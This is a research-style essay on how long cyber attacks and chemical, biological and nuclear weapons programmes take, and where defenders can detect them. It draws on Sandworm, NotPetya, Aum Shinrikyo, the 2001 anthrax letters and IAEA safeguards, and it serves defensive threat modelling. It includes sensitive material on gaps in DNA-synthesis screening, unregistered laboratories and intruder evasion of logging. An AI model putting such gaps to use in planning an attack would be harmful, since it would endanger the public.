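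Defenders had about 19 months between the first email and the blackout. In October 2014 the security company iSight reported that Sandworm was using a previously unknown Windows flaw against energy providers. All the affected utilities discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, early enough to respond, but none of them reported it or acted on it. A threat model that counted the 19 months as protection would have been right about how long the utilities had, but wrong to assume they would use that time to stop the attack.

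A year later Sandworm cut off part of Kyiv's electricity with malware that could in theory have damaged equipment. Maschmeyer says this operation took 31 months, but that includes the 19 months of the earlier attack, whose lessons the hackers reused. The additional work took 12 months. Whether to count earlier work also matters for another attack on the grid, in September 2022, which Mandiant says needed two months of preparation. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, objects that it depended on years of earlier experience with the same kind of control system. He's right that two months understates how long it takes to acquire the ability. But two months is closer to the 2022 victim's detection window, because the hackers had gained that experience in other networks years before.

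Other wartime operations also varied in how long they took. AcidRain, the malware that disabled satellite modems across Europe at the start of the 2022 invasion, probably took over a year. Most of the data-wiping programs that hackers used around the same time took a few weeks at most. An attack on the internet provider UKRTelecom, which cut off more than 80% of its customers, took one month because the hackers had the login details of an employee in occupied territory and didn't need to find a flaw in the network.

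Maschmeyer attributes the pattern to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Hackers who want a severe effect need time to gain deep access to a system they didn't design, and those who want a precise effect need time to learn how the system will react. He concludes that cyber operations have limited strategic value, but Healey (2022) objects that this assessment ignores several key factors. Their disagreement about strategic value doesn't affect the dates of the Ukrainian attacks.

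The longest case in Maschmeyer's article is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Forensic evidence indicates that it took five years to develop. Halstead and Righetti, who attribute it to the United States and Israel, cite a former CIA head's estimate that the whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including mock centrifuges for testing. Very little of that work would have been visible to the plant's staff, so the five years of development can't be counted as time they had to detect the attack. A Belarusian antivirus firm found the worm in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond its target.

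In the SolarWinds operation, hackers attributed to the Russian state hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management program. They were testing code in October 2019, and customers installed the altered updates in the spring of 2020. The operation was discovered in December 2020, about 14 months after the test. During the first few months, only SolarWinds could have noticed the tampering. Customers then received what looked like an ordinary update from a trusted supplier, and the hackers disguised their later communications as the program's normal traffic.

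Espionage also makes the end of the window harder to define, because the harm begins when the first valuable documents leave the network and continues for as long as the intruder stays. Discovering the intruder after six months can't undo the earlier theft, but it can prevent more. When dwell time is long, defenders therefore have a long time to limit the harm, but often very little time to prevent it entirely.

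### Worms

Worms seem to be the best evidence that cyber attacks take hours. WannaCry spread for seven hours and needed no click from the victim, so an office with a vulnerable computer had no suspicious email to notice, no intruder to watch for, and almost no time to detect the attack once it was inside the network.

Microsoft published a patch for the flaws on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers leaked the American exploits on 14 April. WannaCry followed on 12 May, 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya on 27 June, 74 days after it. These dates are from Halstead and Righetti's timeline, so the "within two months" in their summary fits only WannaCry. Defenders had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. The patch was less help against NotPetya, which could also spread to patched machines by taking passwords from the memory of infected ones.

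Both groups had started work before the leak. Security researchers found an early version of WannaCry on 9 February 2017, though it couldn't yet spread by itself. Sandworm began work on NotPetya in December 2016 and, by Maschmeyer's account, tested its methods in attacks that others could observe. Between January and March it tried a similar way of spreading malware on two financial institutions. In May it sent a different program, XData, through the update server of M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting package, and infected 134 victims. On 22 June it used the same route to distribute NotPetya, which it activated five days later.

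How long defenders had to detect NotPetya varied widely. The makers of M.E.Doc had weeks to notice that someone was misusing their server, whose software nobody had updated since 2013. Their customers had five days, and a company that NotPetya reached through a connected network after activation had almost no time.

The same flaw also shows that time to exploit depends heavily on which attacks people know about. It was 59 days if measured to WannaCry, but about minus five years if measured to the first use now known, because the US National Security Agency had developed its exploit for the flaw by 2012 and used it for at least five years. Defenders who relied on the published record in March 2017 would have thought they were ahead of attackers.

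### Ten thousand hours of work

A rough estimate, based largely on SolarWinds, puts the human labour behind a major state-grade operation at 10,000 hours or more. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on that attack, but their companies were among the victims, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the attackers' strength. The estimate uses 200 engineers instead, each working the equivalent of eight 40-hour weeks, for a total of 64,000 hours. The 10,000-hour minimum comes from a separate guess at the least time needed to build a network like that of APT1, a Chinese group with about 1,000 servers for controlling its malware.

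None of these inputs was measured. Fifty people working for eight weeks would total 16,000 hours, and 200 working for a full year would total over 400,000. The figure is useful only as a reminder that large espionage campaigns require an organisation.

It also doesn't apply to every damaging attack. Halstead and Righetti think that making WannaCry or NotPetya took at least one person-year (roughly 2,000 hours) of state-level skill. For older worms, they cite estimates of two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000, and eight person-months for MyDoom in 2004. They attribute the later increase in effort to better security.

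Hours of labour don't translate directly into calendar time. If the work divided neatly, ten people could do 10,000 hours of it in six months, and 200 could do it in a little over a week. But some of the work can't be divided that way. Sandworm had to wait for somebody to open an attachment, and more staff wouldn't necessarily have made that happen sooner. Hackers also do much of the work in private, so the number of hours doesn't tell us how much a defender could see.

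### Which windows are short, and where defenders can see a long operation

Attacks with short windows are mostly those in which the attacker has done the slow work elsewhere. The worm's developers have already built the exploit, the ransomware gang has a partner who installs its tools in advance, and the saboteur at UKRTelecom has an employee's password. The remaining work inside the victim's network can take minutes or hours. Simple data theft also has a short window, because the thief can leave with the first useful files. The common claim about hours is fair for these attacks if it refers to the time inside the network.

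The claim does not hold for most espionage or for sabotage of complex equipment. Spies want to keep their access, and saboteurs often have to study the victim's systems from inside before they can do severe damage. This gives defenders months, and much of the activity they can see comes after first access, such as new connections between machines, logins at odd times and intruders using administrators' tools. Others tend to hold the evidence from before first access, such as the email provider that carries the phishing messages, the security company tracking the group or earlier victims on whom the attackers rehearsed. A utility can benefit from this evidence only if someone passes the warning on.

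Even after an intruder gains access, defenders may not see everything the intruder does. Intruders who use BRICKSTORM choose equipment that security software doesn't cover, and others work through legitimate accounts so that their actions resemble an administrator's. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to a central store that the intruder can't easily reach, and raising an alarm if a device unexpectedly stops sending them, so that cutting off the logs to hide evidence alerts defenders.

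The espionage dwell times suggest that defenders are much more likely to interrupt a long operation than a short one. At a detection rate of 0.6% a day, defenders who need a month to respond would interrupt about 96% of operations that, like the first grid attack, run for 590 days after the first email. Even if they needed only one day to respond, they would interrupt about 2% of operations that last five days, as NotPetya did on the computers of M.E.Doc's customers. Both percentages are probably too high, because they are based on detected cases and assume that somebody acts on the discovery, which the Ukrainian utilities failed to do.

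## How long do chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes take, and where can they be seen?

The histories of weapons programmes can test whether physical work makes them slower and easier to see than intrusions. The best-documented attempt by a non-state group is by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the cult's weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo* with the help of insiders, some of them on death row. Their rule of thumb is that a maker of conventional bombs needs days to produce a weapon, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years.

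The rule covers only the making of the weapon, by somebody who knows how. Aum's own programmes fit it badly.

### Aum Shinrikyo's five years

Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, ordered the biological work after his party lost heavily in the parliamentary election of February 1990. Between March and July his followers sprayed what they believed to be botulinum toxin, a poison made by a bacterium, around Tokyo on 20 to 40 occasions. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the cult noticed. They stopped that autumn and began again in 1992 with anthrax bacteria, but failed again. They made a last attempt with botulinum toxin at a subway station on 15 March 1995.

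Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme carried out its first release less than six months after it began, but five years of intermittent work produced no victims. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the most likely reason is that the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium.

The chemical work went faster once the cult had a competent chemist working on it. An early attempt in the summer of 1990 failed. In June 1993 one of Asahara's deputies gave the job to a follower with a master's degree in chemistry, who made a small laboratory sample of sarin within about a month. The cult first tried to kill somebody with sarin in November 1993, five months after he was given the job, and failed. In June 1994, a year after he was given the job, the cult released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 200. The subway attack came 21 months after he was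 given the job, killed 13 people and sent some 6,000 to hospital.

So "weeks" is accurate only for the first working sample, not for the work that followed. The cult also built a factory to produce sarin in bulk. About a hundred members worked on it, and the United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million, but the factory never produced usable sarin. A threat model that covered only the time from the decision to the first working sample would have excluded most of the activity that could have been detected.

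### What the police could have noticed

People outside the cult repeatedly came across signs of trouble, starting before the weapons work began. Most of the signs in this table come from the chronology by Danzig and colleagues, and the account of what happened to the 1993 samples comes from Bleek.

| Date | What outsiders could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A cult badge in the home of a missing lawyer who had opposed the cult | Police visited the cult 16 days later, when Asahara was abroad |
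| October 1990 | A fraudulent land purchase | Police arrested three leaders, and the cult removed all traces of its weapons work |
| Summer 1993 | A stench from a cult building in Tokyo | Police took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack |
| June 1994 | Sarin released beside the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult | Police suspected a local resident who had weedkiller at home |
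| July and November 1994 | Smells, then a leak, at the compound near Mount Fuji | Police found residue from sarin production in the soil |
| January 1995 | Press reports of the residue | The cult destroyed its stocks and disguised the factory |

In April 1994, two months before the Matsumoto attack, lawyers acting against the cult had also told police in Kanagawa, the prefecture next to Tokyo, what Asahara had been preaching about sarin. Hirata (2001), a member of the lawyers' group, writes that lawyers reported to the same police again that September.

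Danzig and colleagues give several reasons for the inaction. Few people in Japan worried about terrorism at the time, religious bodies enjoyed wide freedom, and the police were fragmented. Japan also had no law against making poison gas, so even with sarin residue as evidence, police could act against the cult only over a particular killing, assault or kidnapping.

In 1995, a kidnapping gave the police something to charge Aum Shinrikyō members with. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, members abducted a follower's brother on 28 February to extract money from him. Fingerprints tied a member to the kidnapping, and police planned to raid the cult on 22 March. As a rough measure of response time, the planned raid came about four months after the leak in November, but only 22 days after the kidnapping. Parliament banned the manufacture of sarin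 in April, the month after the Tokyo subway attack.

The raid also came two days after the subway attack. Asahara's circle had learned that it was coming, planned the attack on 18 March and carried it out on the 20th. The pathway in a threat model usually has a fixed length, but an attacker who already holds most of the ingredients can cut the last stage to a couple of days after learning that defenders are closing in. Defenders therefore have to keep detection secret until they intervene, or they may bring the attack forward.

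The police work was clumsy, but Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure badly disrupted the cult, even though it didn't deter it. The arrests in 1990 had nothing to do with weapons, yet they frightened the cult into abandoning its programmes, and the biological one didn't resume until 1992. The visit about the smell in 1993 drove production out of Tokyo. Because the cult had destroyed its stocks in January 1995, it attacked the subway with a hurried batch about half as potent as the one it used at Matsumoto. A model that counts only complete interdictions would leave out all of these effects.

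Bleek also suggests that a firm response to smaller crimes might prevent larger ones. Cult members secretly disposed of a follower's body in 1988, killed his disillusioned friend the next year, and then murdered the lawyer, his wife and their baby son. Going unpunished made them bolder. If Bleek is right, the detection window for the subway attack opened more than five years earlier, before the cult had a weapons programme.

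### Two attacks with much shorter preparation

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a large commune in Oregon, set out to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. On 29 August, two county commissioners fell ill after drinking water that members gave them during a visit to the commune. In September, members contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, the county's main town, with salmonella. The outbreak made 751 people ill, all of whom survived.

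The commissioners' illness was probably the best warning, and it came less than two weeks before the first restaurant customers fell ill. The purchase of the bacteria had looked routine, because the commune ran a medical clinic whose laboratory bought them from a commercial supplier, as many laboratories do. Health officials blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Police began a serious search for evidence of poisoning only a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his former deputies. The search found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory.

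The anthrax letters of 2001 came in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

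If the department was right, the visible preparation took weeks and happened almost entirely inside one building. Door records showed Ivins spending unusually long evenings in his laboratory in August, September and early October 2001. Because he worked with anthrax for a living, he didn't need to buy the bacteria, rent premises or recruit anybody, and only his colleagues could have noticed the preparation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk because they bypass the checks on identity, authorisation and conduct that would stop an outsider.

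Doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October, which helped to protect other people who had been exposed. But investigators then had only five days to find the sender before the second postmark, and they took almost seven years to settle on Ivins.

Both attacks are exceptions to the rule that biological weapons take months, because the attackers already had access to a working strain and a laboratory. How long a programme takes depends heavily on what its members can do and obtain at the start, much as a hacker with a stolen password can skip months of work.

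### Nuclear material and the inspectors' clock

Only governments are known to have built nuclear weapons. The United States took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942 to its first test, and China took nearly ten from its January 1955 decision to build a bomb. Most countries without nuclear weapons are legally required to let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

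The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the terms used in that check. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. The timeliness detection goals are the agency's deadlines for detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

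| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds or as scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

In every row the goal is at least as long as the conversion time, so the IAEA could meet its goal for metal and still discover a theft three weeks after the state had finished the components. An alarm that late would not count as timely detection. Responding to a state also usually means diplomacy, sanctions or war, which all take longer than sending guards.

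*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the US think tank NPEC, reproduces an IAEA glossary passage saying that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The conversion times assume that the state already has every secret facility it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. These assumptions make the numbers look more reasonable, since a country starting from nothing would need years to get that far, and the work would give intelligence agencies plenty to find.

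So the IAEA's timing covers only the final stage for a state that has prepared everything else in secret. That is a sensible worst case for planning inspections, but a poor estimate of how long a nuclear programme takes or of the whole detection window. The same passage allows longer detection times where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, so the timing depends on its judgement about what the state might be hiding.

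### Nuclear breakout time and the Iranian estimates

Nuclear breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do it. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb itself, which could add months or more. The term is unrelated to breakout in a computer network.

Before the 2015 nuclear deal, US officials estimated Iran's nuclear breakout time at two to three months. The deal's limits on enrichment were meant to keep it at a year or more. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran enriched more uranium to higher levels, using better centrifuges. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the breakout time was about 12 days. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said it was one or two weeks.

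If the breakout time is a year, inspectors can miss several visits and still leave governments months to act. With a breakout time of 12 days, even weekly visits to the enrichment plants could leave governments as few as five days. Frequent access therefore became more valuable as Iran's breakout time shrank, but Iran was restricting that access during the same period.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that, when the attacks began, Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapon grade. Its inspectors left the country in early July, and in November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months. Estimating nuclear breakout time requires knowing how much material and how many working centrifuges a country has. With no inspectors at the bombed sites, outsiders could check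 neither, so any estimate from those months relied on intelligence and assumption.

Undeclared sites are harder to monitor than declared ones, because inspectors mostly visit the sites a state has told them about. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities and missed a weapons programme that was partly at the same site. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, a year or more after construction began. Iran admitted to a second plant, Fordow, in September 2009, after Western agencies had been watching the site for some years. Syria worked on a reactor in the desert for about six years before Israel destroyed it in September 2007.

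All of these were discovered late but before the state had a bomb, so in these cases the years of construction left enough time for detection. Most of the detection came from intelligence agencies, exiles and a war. However, the list can't include programmes that are still secret, and detection often didn't stop the programme. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent, and 14 years later, in 2006, North Korea tested its first weapon.

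### What the data on plots can show

Individual cases are a poor guide to how often police stop an attacker, because the famous cases are the ones in which the attack caused harm. Larger collections of plots should give a better estimate.

In US terrorism cases, Smith and colleagues (2015) found that lone actors averaged about 1,900 days from first preparatory act to arrest, and groups about 370. If arrests came at a constant rate, the daily chance of arrest would be about 0.05% for a lone actor and 0.27% for a group. Police would then arrest 9% of lone actors and 39% of groups within a 180-day pathway. The daily rate for groups happens to be close to the 0.2% assumed earlier for an invented weapons programme.

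The difference between lone actors and groups is plausible, because a group has more people who can talk, buy things or make mistakes, but the rates are uncertain. Like dwell times, the averages leave out everyone who escaped detection, so the true rates should be lower. There is also a bias in the other direction, because time is measured until arrest, even if the attacks came years before. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", sent his first bomb in 1978 and remained free until 1996. A few cases like his would lengthen the average for lone actors and make the police look slower at stopping first attacks than they are. The first preparatory act may also have been private. Most terrorists use guns or ordinary bombs, which require different preparation from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

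One database records 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and counts 263 (45%) as successful. Some people give up, get cheated by a seller or fail in the laboratory, so the other 55% is not the share that police stopped. The true success rate is probably lower than 45%, because hoaxes and abandoned plans are less likely to be recorded than attacks that hurt people.

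Counting attempts is hard even with full knowledge of a case. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor in the Aum cult who helped make its weapons, pointed out to Danzig that one could count the 1990 sprayings as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or as no attack, since the liquid wasn't toxic. Anyone building a database has to choose one of these counts, and the choice changes the success rate.

Studies of leakage, where attackers tell others what they intend, disagree even more. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) found that about 64% of 119 lone actors had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. A European project led by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported 46% in 2016. Meloy and Gill reported 85% the same year, although they drew largely on the same people as the 2014 study. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from how the studies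 define a leak. For example, a remark to a brother about wanting revenge may count under one definition but not another.

All three percentages also measure how many known attackers talked, whereas a friend who hears an alarming remark needs to know how many people who talk like that go on to attack. That share is surely tiny. The friend may also not report the remark, and the police may do nothing if he does, as the lawyers in Kanagawa found.

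Because records are so thin, modellers rely on judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone actor starts an epidemic with a virus made in a laboratory. Among people with the skill to make the virus, he expects between a third and two thirds to be caught or stopped before they succeed, depending on their training. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the whole model and reached similar medians overall, with wide uncertainty. His range is far higher than the 9% implied by the lone-actor averages, but the two needn't agree, because a lone virologist has to do much more than someone with a rifle. His estimate also doesn't specify when in the pathway people are caught or stopped, which one would need to know to judge the effect of a faster attacker.

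### Purchases, DNA orders, premises and people

Outsiders have four main places to catch a weapons programme, and the law supports them unevenly.

Suppliers can notice a purchase. Aum had hardly any trouble buying what it wanted, and its chemist ordered his first equipment openly through one of the cult's companies because, by his own account, he didn't think he was doing anything illegal. Buying would be harder now. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires member states to ban private chemical weapons and to declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit those plants. In the European Union, sellers must report suspicious transactions in listed explosive ingredients within 24 hours. In the United States, however, the federal security programme for high-risk chemical sites lapsed in July 2023, and Congress hadn't revived it by the end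 of 2025.

In at least one clear case, purchases exposed a plot before an attack. In June 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had already produced a small amount of the poison ricin. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his online orders and passed on a warning. His months of preparation left time to catch him, but only because somebody was monitoring that kind of purchase and could reach the police in the right country.

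DNA synthesis is a more specialised checkpoint. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories around the world, and many screen both the order and the customer. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. It used to take place in a few specialised facilities, but many companies now offer it and laboratories can buy benchtop machines, so the checks have to cover far more places. Screening would not have caught Aum, the Rajneeshees or the sender of the 2001 letters, because none of them ordered synthetic DNA.

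The legal backing for screening gene synthesis orders is weak. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, screen voluntarily. A 2024 US framework would have required recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen, but it wouldn't have bound private buyers. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised framework within 90 days, but none had appeared by the end of the year. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. A modeller who counts screening as a checkpoint should therefore assume a chance of detection well below what a good screening company achieves on its own orders, since an attacker may never deal with such a company.

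Premises are hard to hide completely, as the neighbours' complaints about Aum showed. In December 2022, a city code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and many vials, some labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The business sold medical test kits. Prosecutors charged its operator over the kits and over false statements to officials, but nobody showed that he had planned an attack.

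Reedley is better evidence about inspection than about terrorism. US law requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous microbes and toxins to register, admit inspectors and submit their staff to background checks. This system works well for laboratories that register, but nobody was responsible for finding a private one that received no federal money and didn't register. If the hose had run through the back of the building, the laboratory might have operated for much longer. The gap is wider internationally, because the Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the chemical and nuclear treaties, has no inspectors.

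People who talk about a plot are the oldest source of warnings. In Britain it is a crime to withhold information that one knows might help to prevent an act of terrorism. US law generally punishes people for actively concealing a serious crime, but not for staying silent about one. Groups work hard to prevent leaks. Aum kept its weapons work to a small inner circle, and in December 1994 it killed a man it suspected of being a police informant. Fear of detection can also lengthen a programme that nobody has detected. Danzig and colleagues argue that Aum's reliance on trusted members put the wrong specialists in charge and led to delays and failures.

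### Whether months of preparation have led to detection

These programmes have often left signs, but authorities have rarely stopped them in time. Police did stop the Cologne plot. Aum, the Rajneeshees and the anthrax sender all carried out attacks, but we know about them because they did, and people who abandon a plot out of fear may leave no record. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what percentage of plots are stopped. The luckiest discoveries came through land fraud, bad smells and a garden hose, so the chance of detection depended less on how long a programme lasted than on whether someone had a reason to investigate.

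They also suggest that threat models should assume longer response times for weapons programmes. With the invented 180-day pathway and a detection rate of 0.2% a day, defenders who respond within a week interrupt 29% of attempts. If they take four months, as the Japanese police did after finding sarin residue, they interrupt only 11%. If they take 22 days, as the same police did once they had a kidnapping to investigate, they interrupt 27%. For police with no other crime to investigate, a law against making the weapon would interrupt more attempts than doubling the detection rate.

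## What can still be done once an attack has taken effect?

Once an attack has taken effect, defenders can only prevent harm that hasn't happened yet or repair harm that is reversible. A threat model should therefore count post-impact response as reducing the size of the harm, separately from the chance of stopping the attack before impact. How much the response helps depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent compared with how long defenders need to discover the attack and act. In the invented card theft, the bank had thirty days to cancel the cards, but people close to a nuclear explosion have no such period.

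| Attack | When the harm happens | What a response can still prevent | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contagious disease | Days to weeks after exposure | Illness in people who get treatment before symptoms | Deaths among people treated too late |
| Contagious disease | Weeks to months, growing as it spreads | Further infections | Infections that have already happened |
| Chemical | Minutes to hours | Deaths among people treated quickly, further exposure | Lasting injury |
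| Nuclear | Seconds for the blast, hours to days for fallout | Much of the exposure to fallout | The blast and the fires |
| Cyber | Seconds to months | Spread to more systems, long outages | Theft of secrets, physical damage, deaths |

### Treatment before symptoms

Inhalational anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the number of people at risk doesn't grow after the release. Those exposed feel well for days, and antibiotics usually prevent the disease if taken during that time. Officials often learn of the attack only from the first patients, and then have to get antibiotics to everyone else at risk before they fall ill.

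*The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) models an attack that exposes 100,000 people in a suburb. Without preventive treatment, 50,000 of them fall ill and 32,875 die. The table gives the paper's upper estimates of how much money treatment would save, mostly the future earnings of people who would otherwise have died.

| Day treatment starts | Loss prevented | Share of the day 0 figure |
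|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22.4 billion | 100% |
| 1 | $20.1 billion | 90% |
| 2 | $15.9 billion | 71% |
| 3 | $8.4 billion | 38% |
| 4 | $4.2 billion | 19% |
| 5 | $2.1 billion | 9% |
| 6 | $1.0 billion | 5% |

Delaying treatment from day 2 to day 3 costs the most, about $7.4 billion, because Kaufmann and colleagues assume that more people fall ill on day 3 than on any other day. They conclude that treatment has to start within 72 hours to prevent the most deaths. Officials would have much longer to respond to brucellosis, because most patients in the model fall ill four weeks or more after exposure.

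The 72-hour figure depends heavily on the assumed incubation period, and later estimates of that period are longer. *Modeling Tool for Decision Support during Early Days of an Anthrax Event* (Rainisch, Meltzer and colleagues, 2017) uses a median of about seven days. *Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax* gives a median of ten to twelve days, depending on the dose. Six postal workers infected by the 2001 letters fell ill after 4.5 days on average, but antibiotics may have prevented cases with longer incubation periods, which would make that average too low.

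With a longer incubation period, delay in the first days causes fewer deaths, and the steep losses come later. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* estimates that detection saves roughly 1,400 lives whether it comes on day 1, 2 or 3, and that a delay from day 4 to day 5 loses more lives than a delay from day 1 to day 2. In both models, delay does the most damage when most of the victims are falling ill. Starting treatment within 72 hours is a sensible, cautious target for planners, but treatment that starts later could still save many people.

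Faster detection helps only if treatment follows quickly. *Emergency response to an anthrax attack* (Wein, Craft and Kaplan, 2003) simulates a release over a city of 10.8 million people that infects about 1.5 million. If the response begins after 48 hours, 123,400 people die, according to *Advance distribution of antibiotics called key to combating anthrax attack* (CIDRAP News, 2003). *A silent bomb* (Webb, 2003) reports that about 70,000 would still die if detection took six hours, and that the 48-hour toll would double if detection took 4.8 days. Each day of delay therefore adds roughly 31,000 deaths between six and 48 hours, and 44,000 after that.

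Many of the remaining deaths come from waits for antibiotics and hospital care. In the main scenario, antibiotics reach people up to four days after the diagnosis, according to Scientific American's *Mathematical Model Estimates Impact of Large-Scale Anthrax Attack*. Wein told the magazine that the response has to be "measured in hours, not days". Removing the wait for antibiotics, either by handing them out before any attack or by using 7.5 times as many distributors, would nearly halve the deaths. Removing the wait for hospital care would cut deaths to fewer than 300 if hospitals also sorted patients by age or symptoms, but it would take 75 times as many trained staff. The estimate of fewer than 300 deaths looks optimistic, because 5 of the 11 people with inhalational anthrax in 2001 died even though hospitals were not overwhelmed.

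Officials also have to decide before they know how large the attack is. Rainisch and colleagues tested their forecasting tool on an invented outbreak of 700 cases, modelled on a 1979 leak from a Soviet bioweapons facility. With one day of case counts, the tool projected about 27,600 cases, nearly forty times too many. With two days of counts it projected 1,441, and with four days, 750. Officials don't need an exact total to start handing out antibiotics, so waiting four days for a good estimate would be a mistake. The total matters more for deciding how many hospital beds and staff to request.

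The tool also projects that a slow antibiotic campaign reaching 40% of people would prevent about a quarter of cases, and a fast one reaching 90% would prevent 79%. The share of people who chose to take the antibiotics mattered more than any other feature of the campaign, including its speed. Even with the best campaign, about a third of the expected deaths would still occur.

### Does a fast response make prevention less valuable?

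Kaufmann and colleagues argue that most preparedness money should go to rapid response. They treat preparedness as insurance and calculate the highest annual premium worth paying by multiplying the reduction in the probability of an attack by the loss that treatment could avoid. Lowering the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1% is then worth $201 million a year if treatment starts immediately, but only $9 million if it starts on day 6.

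This understates the value of prevention when the response is slow, because preventing an attack also spares the people whom treatment would reach too late. Kaufmann and colleagues put the total loss without treatment at $26.2 billion. Starting treatment on day 6 saves only $1.0 billion of that. Prevention would save the remaining $25.2 billion, so the same reduction in probability is worth about $227 million a year. If treatment starts at once, only $3.8 billion remains, and the reduction is worth about $35 million a year.

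A good response partly replaces prevention. A threat model that assumes fast treatment will reduce the harm from an attack should therefore give less weight to interdicting that attack. Interdiction matters most when little of the harm can be treated or repaired.

### How long recognition took in 2001

A laboratory identified the anthrax bacterium in a Florida patient's sample on 3 October 2001, 15 days after the first letters were postmarked. All nine people in the first group of cases were already ill by then, according to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002). Seven had the skin form of the disease, which few American doctors had ever seen.

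Doctors recognized the disease much faster once they knew what to look for. The median time from first symptoms to a laboratory diagnosis was 17 days for the first nine patients and six days for the other thirteen. Defenders should therefore have more useful time in an attack with an agent that doctors already expect than in the first attack of its kind, even if the incubation period is the same.

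Treating people in time also depends on knowing who was exposed, as one of the second batch of anthrax letters shows. The letter to Senator Tom Daschle passed through a Washington mail centre on 12 October, according to *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001*, and his staff opened it on 15 October. They saw the powder, and officials quickly gave antibiotics to people nearby. Nasal swabs from 28 people in the Senate building tested positive, but none of the senator's staff fell ill.

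Nobody gave the postal workers antibiotics that day because investigators didn't expect a sealed envelope to infect the people who handled it. On 16 October, four postal workers in the Washington area fell ill, and two of them later died. A hospital admitted the first suspected case from the mail centre late on 19 October, a week after the letter had passed through. The discovery on 15 October came in time to help the senator's staff, and perhaps the postal workers, but officials protected only the people they believed to be at risk.

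About 32,000 people started antibiotics during the 2001 anthrax attacks. Jernigan and colleagues report no later cases among exposed people who started antibiotics at the suspected sites, although nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have fallen ill. New York's health department had been writing plans for mass antibiotic distribution since early 1999. *An Ounce of Prevention is a Ton of Work* (Blank, Moskin and Zucker, 2003) reports that these plans let the department respond rapidly to six separate situations in 2001.

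### When infections double

With a contagious disease, the number of people at risk grows while officials are still looking for the cause. If infections double every d days, detecting the outbreak s days earlier reduces the number of infections at detection by a factor of 2^(s/d). With a doubling time of four days, detection ten days earlier reduces it by a factor of about 5.7, for example from 5,700 infections to 1,000. For the same ten days, the factor is 32 if infections double every two days and 2.4 if they double every eight.

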